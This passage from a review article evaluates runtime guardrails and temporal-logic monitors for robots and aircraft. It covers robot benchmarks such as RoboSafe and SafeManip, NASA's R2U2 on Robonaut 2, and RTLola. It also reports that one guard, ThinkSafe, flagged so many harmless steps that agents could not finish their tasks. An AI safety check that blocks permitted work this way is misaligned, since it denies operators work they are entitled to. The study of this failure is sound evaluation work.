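| Safe tasks completed | 96.2% | 24.1% | 91.2% | 89.0% |

The guardrail stopped nearly all the contextual hazards, but almost two-thirds of the long tasks still had no safe plan. Even so, it greatly improved results on long tasks, which the other two guardrails didn't improve at all. A good per-action guard can do badly on these tasks because of false alarms: ThinkSafe flagged so many harmless steps as dangerous that the agents often couldn't finish.

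The robot didn't necessarily cause harm in every task without a safe plan, since a plan that breaks down halfway also counts against the guardrail. The ablation studies also don't show which part of *RoboSafe* produced the results. They vary the guardrail's model and a memory retrieval setting, but they don't test the system without its temporal rules.

The temporal check reads a list of named actions. On a physical robot, "turn off stove" may appear in the list even though the gripper slipped off the knob. Wang and colleagues tested the guardrail on a small robot arm, where it stopped the arm from swinging a knife and from dropping a wooden block onto a figure lying below. Both hazards are contextual, and the trials included no temporal rule, so all the evidence for *RoboSafe*'s sequence checks comes from simulation, as does LabGuard's.

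Prompting a VLA to be careful is a poor substitute for a guard. When Huang and colleagues added a short safety prompt to one version of GR00T N1.5, its success rate fell from 43.9% to 26.4%, but its violation rate fell only from 71.8% to 69.4%. A long prompt that listed the hazards cut success to 6.9% and violations to 65.1%. They call this test exploratory. The same version also had different rates in their main comparison of training methods, with 54.7% success and 35.5% violations, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

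Rule checks can instead improve the policy before deployment. Fan and colleagues had π0.5 attempt LIBERO tasks 1,600 times and paired 607 safe successes with unsafe ones from the same starting point. Training the policy to prefer the safe run in each pair raised its share of safe runs from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs, and lowered its success rate by less than one percentage point. The method should work with any rule that can label a finished run, including a rule about the order of actions, but this test used only limits that apply at a single moment.

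### False alarms and checks by people

Huang and colleagues made the most thorough check for false alarms. They ran the *SafeManip* monitor on recordings of people steering the robot successfully, where violations should be rare. It flagged 0.73% of rule checks on RoboCasa365 and 0.10% on LIBERO, compared with 6.6% and 0.8% for the learned policies. The 100 human judgements used to test the contact limit came from these recordings and agreed with the monitor on all 81 violations and all 19 passes.

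This is strong evidence that the rules and thresholds seldom flag careful human movements. It is weaker evidence about learned policies, which fumble and retry in ways that people don't. The review is also weak evidence about missed violations. Even if the monitor wrongly passed 14% of such cases, a random sample of 19 would have at least a 5% chance of containing none of those errors. The reviewing software also displayed the monitor's verdict, which could have influenced the judgement. The monitor read exact positions and contacts from the simulator, so the check didn't cover errors in perception.

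The closest measure to a false-alarm rate in *RoboSafe* is the drop in completed safe tasks, from 96.2% to 89.0%. If an operator gave the robot 100 harmless tasks a week, it would complete about seven fewer because of the guardrail.

Two of the benchmarks include runs on physical robots, in which people rather than a monitor judged safety. In a pilot with a tabletop arm, Fan and colleagues labelled videos and found that 4 of the 26 successful runs were unsafe. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 34%.

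Peng and colleagues compared three policies in matched simulated and physical scenes. They ran each of twelve combinations of policy and setting 30 times in simulation and 30 times on the robot. The correlation between simulated and physical results was 0.91 for success rates, 0.88 for safe success rates, and 0.09 for violation rates. A simulator may therefore be a fair guide to which policy will complete more tasks safely, but the violation percentages from these benchmarks can't be used to estimate violation rates in a real kitchen. The physical tasks involved retrieving objects from clutter and opening a drawer, so they didn't test the rules about jars and lids.

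### What each study tested

| Study | Does it isolate sequence-only harm? | What the monitor or guard did | Where the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SafeManip*, Huang and colleagues | No. Checks of the current state dominate the triggers, and the contamination was scripted | Scored recorded runs | Simulator state |
| *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan and colleagues | No. The rules are momentary limits | Scored finished runs and labelled training data | Simulator state; human video labels in the real-arm pilot |
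| *ManiGuard*, Peng and colleagues | Partly. Jar and Lid tasks test order, but the state of the lid can reveal the violation | Scored runs as they happened and filtered training data | Simulator state; a human operator's judgement on the physical robot |
| *SENTINEL*, Zhan and colleagues | Partly. Overall rates mix ordering rules with invariants | Scored plans and sampled runs | Simulator state |
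| IS-Bench, as used by Sima and colleagues | Partly. Follow-ups have their own score, without a deadline | Scored runs | Simulator state |
| Persistent obligations, Sima and colleagues | Partly. Memory helps with follow-ups, but a sensor could replace much of it | Added advice to the planner's prompt | A vision-language model reading simulated images |
| *CAPSafe*, Farag and colleagues | No. It counts leftover hazards among many others | Scored plans, without temporal logic | Written descriptions in a text simulator |
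| *RoboSafe*, Wang and colleagues | Partly. Long tasks test temporal rules separately, but failures to finish also count | Blocked actions and inserted missing ones | The agent's action history, and a vision-language model for visible objects |

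## Evidence from deployed robots, aircraft and vehicles

Nearly all tests of learned policies ran in simulators, but engineers have also put temporal-logic monitors on real machines, mostly aircraft with conventional control software. These cases test the monitors with noisy sensors, small computers and unplanned faults.

A case shows more the closer it came to ordinary use. In a *replay*, the monitor reads data from an earlier run, so the noise is real but an alarm can't change what happens. Tests on *laboratory hardware* also subject the monitor to the limits of the machine's own chips and timing. In a *field trial*, the machine works outside the laboratory under supervision. In *routine service*, the machine does its regular job, and nobody picks the conditions to suit the test.

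Few monitors have got far up this scale. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) counted two runtime verification tools that had met the demands of real-world deployment. One was R2U2, which researchers at NASA and several universities built to monitor a machine's signals without changing its control software. It uses mission-time temporal logic, in which every temporal operator has a time limit, given in whole time steps.

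### Replays of recorded flights

Schumann, Rozier and colleagues, in *Towards Real-time, On-board, Hardware-supported Sensor and Software Health Management*, ran R2U2 on flight data from NASA's Swift, an experimental electric aircraft with a 13-metre wingspan. One of their rules was:

□(takeoff → ◇[0,40 s] altitude ≥ 600 ft)

One rule required the aircraft to reach 600 feet within 40 seconds of the takeoff command, though elsewhere the paper gives the limit as five minutes. A second required the altitude to rise within two seconds whenever the aircraft had been moving upwards for five seconds. Both rules held throughout the recording, so the replay shows that they raised no false alarm on that flight, but it does not show that they would catch a violation.

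The recording contained one real fault, a temporary failure of the laser altimeter. A Bayesian network, not the temporal rules, detected it. The network compared the laser altimeter with a barometric one and with the aircraft's motion sensors to identify which instrument was probably wrong. This comparison requires several sensors but hardly any history, because the disagreement is visible while it lasts.

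The replays of DROID robot recordings and Waymo driving scenes provide the same grade of evidence. Their monitors had to extract facts from images, which is a harder task.

### Robonaut 2 and a fault nobody had recorded

After NASA sent the humanoid robot Robonaut 2 to the International Space Station, position sensors in its leg joints sometimes started up with an error of about 120 degrees. The control system treated this as a dangerously large force on the joint, so the robot froze until an operator on the ground had worked out the cause. In *Embedding Online Runtime Verification for Fault Disambiguation on Robonaut2*, Kempa, Zhang and colleagues wanted a monitor that could tell which sensor had failed. They worked on Robonaut hardware on loan from NASA, not on the robot in orbit.

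The monitor had to fit into the unused part of a field-programmable gate array, a reconfigurable chip, beside the robot's knee. The existing version of R2U2 was too big, so Kempa and colleagues redesigned its algorithms. Adding the new version raised the chip's logic use from 51% to 80% and its memory use from 2 to 27 of 32 blocks. The monitor runs in its own circuits, so it doesn't slow the joint controller. Operators can also load new rules without rebuilding the circuits, which is important because nobody can bring the robot home.

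The first rules came from the Robonaut team's description of the fault. Each joint has two absolute position sensors and a motor encoder, which counts the motor's rotation. Under those rules, if the two sensors differed by more than one radian (57 degrees), the one that didn't match the encoder was faulty. A Robonaut on Earth later developed the same fault, and the recording showed the encoder jumping to an impossible 998 radians. Because the encoder failed at the same moment, it couldn't be used to identify the faulty sensor.

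The revised rules look for the sensor that jumped. They divide the joint's range into six regions, and for each region *n* the rule for the first sensor is:

(aₙ ∧ ¬e) ∧ □[1,2](¬aₙ ∧ e) → first sensor faulty

Here aₙ means the first sensor reads a position in region *n*, and e means the encoder is out of range. The rule identifies the first sensor as faulty if its reading was in the region while the encoder was normal, then outside the region for the next two steps while the encoder was out of range. This rule does need memory, because after the fault the two sensors disagree and only the earlier reading shows which one changed.

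The matching formula for the second sensor appears to contain a misprint. It checks the second sensor's region before the jump but the first sensor's region after it. As written, it would flag the second sensor when the first one jumped. Kempa and colleagues had used a solver to confirm that their rules could be satisfied and could also be violated, but a formula with this mistake would pass that test.

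When the researchers played recordings of the fault through the real hardware, the monitor caught it and raised no false alarms. But they had revised the rules after studying such recordings, so this was not a test on unseen data. The two plotted recordings last about 65 and 40 seconds, far too short to estimate how often the monitor would raise a false alarm over months. The most useful result may be that the first rules failed. They matched the description of the fault given by experts on the robot, but the first real recording showed that the description was wrong.

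### Two harmless events in a telling order

The closest aircraft counterpart to the raw-meat rule comes from *R2U2 monitoring and diagnosis of security threats* (Moosbrugger, 2017), which studies attacks on NASA's DragonEye, a small drone. It considers an attacker who changes the control software's settings in mid-flight so that the drone pitches up and down. Only a change of settings followed by a long oscillation suggests an attack, because operators may legitimately change those settings and turbulence can also make a drone pitch.

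The core of the published rule is:

◇[0,2000] C ∧ ◇[0,2000] □[0,300] O

C means a command to change a setting arrived, and O means the drone is oscillating. At five steps a second, the rule covers a 400-second window and an oscillation lasting at least 60 seconds. In the published run, the monitor flagged both attacks the researchers staged, one causing a slow oscillation and the other a fast one.

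However, the formula only requires both events to happen within the window, so it is also true if the oscillation comes before the command. An operator who adjusted the controls in response to turbulence would look like an attacker. A simpler formula earlier in the same article, C ∧ ◇[100,200] O in the same notation, requires the command to come first. Moosbrugger estimates that writing and revising the two rules took about ten hours, and that setting up and running the simulations took another 30.

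This evidence comes from simulation and from the drone's flight computer in a laboratory. Moosbrugger reports one demonstration flight for each kind of attack, after adjusting the thresholds by trial and error. The study does not give rates for missed attacks or false alarms.

Moosbrugger recounts that in 2000 the pilot of a Predator drone accidentally sent a command that erased the aircraft's control settings and radio frequencies. The command was harmless on the ground, but the drone was in the air, and it crashed at a cost of $3.7 million. One of the study's rules bans such commands from takeoff until landing. A monitor could enforce this rule without remembering the takeoff if a sensor detected whether the aircraft was airborne.

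### From research tools to flight software

RTLola, a monitoring language from Saarland University, has come closer to use in ordinary flight. It is *stream-based*, meaning that an engineer writes formulas that compute new streams of values from sensor readings and earlier values. For the chicken on the counter, one stream could hold the total minutes out of the refrigerator, calculated from its own last value and the newest reading. The running total is then part of the rule, whereas signal temporal logic needs a separate program to supply it.

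In *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020) developed RTLola monitors for ARTIS, a family of unmanned research aircraft at the German Aerospace Center. Their tool checks that the rules are consistent and calculates how much memory is needed to monitor them. It then translates the rules into a circuit, with a formal guarantee that the monitor can't interfere with the aircraft's normal operation. Earlier work on ARTIS covered log files and a flight computer on a test rig, so this case counts as at least laboratory hardware evidence.

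The aircraft maker Volocopter used the same language in field trials. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) describes monitors at each stage of the company's development work. The monitors analysed log files, checked on test benches that suppliers' components delivered their data on time, and checked safety requirements during test flights. Many of these checks concern system health, such as whether data arrives late, which is much easier to recognise than a contaminated gripper.

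NASA's Copilot compiles rules into C programs that use a fixed amount of memory, so it needs no special chip. *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) presents a way to generate monitors for ROS 2, the current version of the Robot Operating System, from written requirements. It doesn't record faults caught by those monitors, so it doesn't yet have a place on the scale.

ROS monitors are the easiest kind to attach to a robot with a learned policy, because the robot's programs already exchange messages and a monitor can read them whether the commands come from a neural network or hand-written code. Two earlier tools, ROSRV and DeRoS, generate such monitors automatically. Kempa and colleagues rejected both for Robonaut because they run as ordinary software, add considerable overhead and read only what the robot's programs publish. The last limit would matter most on a kitchen robot, because a monitor could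 not detect contact with raw chicken unless someone added a program to recognise it and publish a message.

NASA's Lunar Gateway project also surveyed the available tools and chose R2U2 to monitor the software that manages its spacecraft, a planned space station near the Moon. In *Improving Usability and Trust in Real-Time Verification*, Kempa, Johannsen and Rozier describe R2U2's conversion from research program to flight software as of June 2022. They had written 66 tests of individual functions and compared R2U2's output with that of a slower, simpler program on more than 2,000 combinations of rules and inputs.

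R2U2 now gives the verdict "inactive" to a rule whose trigger never occurs. The older version needed three separate formulas to distinguish this case. R2U2's developers still call writing specifications the biggest bottleneck in verifying autonomous systems.

### Traffic rules on the road

Road vehicles are a promising application for rules about the order of events. A monitor can check that a car came to a complete stop before entering a junction using only a speed reading, a map and one bit of memory, and cars already have the speed reading and the map.

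Most of the work on enforcing such rules has been tested only in simulation. REDriver checks the Apollo driving system's planned path against traffic laws written in signal temporal logic, and changes the path when the robustness gets too low. Its tests ran in a simulator, as did ProbGuard's tests with yellow lights. A simulator gives the monitor the true colour of the light, which a real car has to recognise in glare and rain.

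One monitor, EgMon, used data from a real autonomous research vehicle. It read messages recorded from the vehicle's internal network, so the engineers didn't have to alter any certified component. According to Kempa and colleagues, it detected safety violations but raised too many false alarms for a machine like Robonaut. The test was a replay, so the monitor's output never determined whether the vehicle braked.

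### Safeguards with a long service record

Simpler safeguards have worked in routine service for years. Under the industrial robot standard ISO 10218, revised in 2025, a robot that shares space with people can use *speed and separation monitoring*, which stops the robot before a person can reach it. The required distance covers how far the person and the robot travel while the system reacts and the robot brakes, plus allowances for measurement error.

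One robot arm moves at half a metre per second and needs 0.55 seconds and 21 centimetres to stop. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 88 centimetres in that time. The arm therefore has to begin its stop while the person is at least 1.09 metres away, plus any allowance for error. The safety functions that stop the arm usually have two independent channels, so that one broken part can't disable them.

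The US Air Force's automatic ground collision avoidance system has flown on F-16 fighters since 2014. It continuously predicts the aircraft's emergency recovery path and compares it with a terrain map. When the recovery would only just clear the ground, the system takes over, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. Lockheed Martin, which developed it with the Air Force and NASA, credits it with saving more than ten pilots. In principle, it is the backup controller of Abate and colleagues with one recovery manoeuvre and one hazard.

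Both safeguards show that an automatic override can earn trust on dangerous machines. Their success doesn't carry over to rules about the order of events, because the conditions that make them reliable are missing there:

| | Separation monitoring | Ground collision avoidance | Raw-meat rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verdict depends on | Current distance and speed | Current position and motion, and a terrain map | Past contacts and washes |
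| How long one wrong reading matters | Until the next correct reading | Until the next correct reading | Until the next wash, or longer |
| Source of the facts | Safety-rated scanners and joint sensors | Navigation instruments and a stored map | A vision program that recognises food |
| Response | Stop | Roll upright and pull up | Wash, discard the food or clean a dish, depending on what happened |

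The first two also apply one rule in every task. A separation monitor works the same way whether the robot is welding or packing boxes, so each hour of service tests the same few lines of logic. A kitchen monitor may have twenty rules, most of which will rarely apply. If a rule applied only twice in a thousand hours, the absence of accidents in that time would be little evidence of whether the rule works.

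### Learned policies on physical robots

The machines in the aircraft and Robonaut cases ran conventional control software. The hardware evidence for learned systems is more limited. The physical trials of RoboGuard, *RoboSafe* and the automaton-guided pouring robot were all laboratory hardware tests, and *RoboSafe*'s tests included no temporal rule.

A pilot by Fan and colleagues is the nearest hardware evidence on how often a VLA completes a task unsafely. They used an SO-101, a low-cost arm with five joints, a gripper and two cameras, and trained SmolVLA on 200 demonstrations recorded on that arm. The robot then had to move a package from a table with other objects on it into a box, ten times for each of four packages. It succeeded in all ten attempts with a packet of strawberry jello but in only four with a blue can.

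In all four unsafe successes, the package slipped or fell from the gripper too early but still ended up in the box. In one, the robot also moved another object. The *SafeManip* rule on stable grasps describes the loss of grip exactly, though detecting it takes hardly any memory.

In this pilot, one of the researchers watched each video and labelled it once, and no monitor ran. The researchers could score only two of their eight kinds of rule: movement of other objects and stability of the grasp. The arm had no calibrated force sensing, so they could not score the contact and torque limits. The packages were sealed, so tilting them didn't matter, and the researchers had not validated a model for detecting when the arm collides with itself.

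Fan and colleagues also identified nine signals that a physical robot would need to run all eight kinds of rule automatically. A standard arm provides three of them, and five need calibration or instruments that many arms lack. The ninth, how far other objects have moved, needs an external tracking system. All nine describe the present state of the arm and the objects, so a record of what the gripper touched earlier would be an additional requirement.

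Other runtime checks for robot agents have also been tested only in simulation. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) built a layer that doesn't use temporal logic but approves each action before it starts and monitors it during execution. Over 1,000 simulated trials, the layer blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions. It also detected 61.3% of the violations caused by conditions changing during an action, while filters that check only before the action starts detected none.

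Among the companies in these cases, only Volocopter used a formal monitor on its own product, and it did so while developing an aircraft. A robot maker could already be running a temporal-logic monitor alongside a learned policy without having published anything about it. Outsiders could judge such a monitor only if the company released its rules, the number of times each rule applied, and the violations that the monitor missed and people found later.
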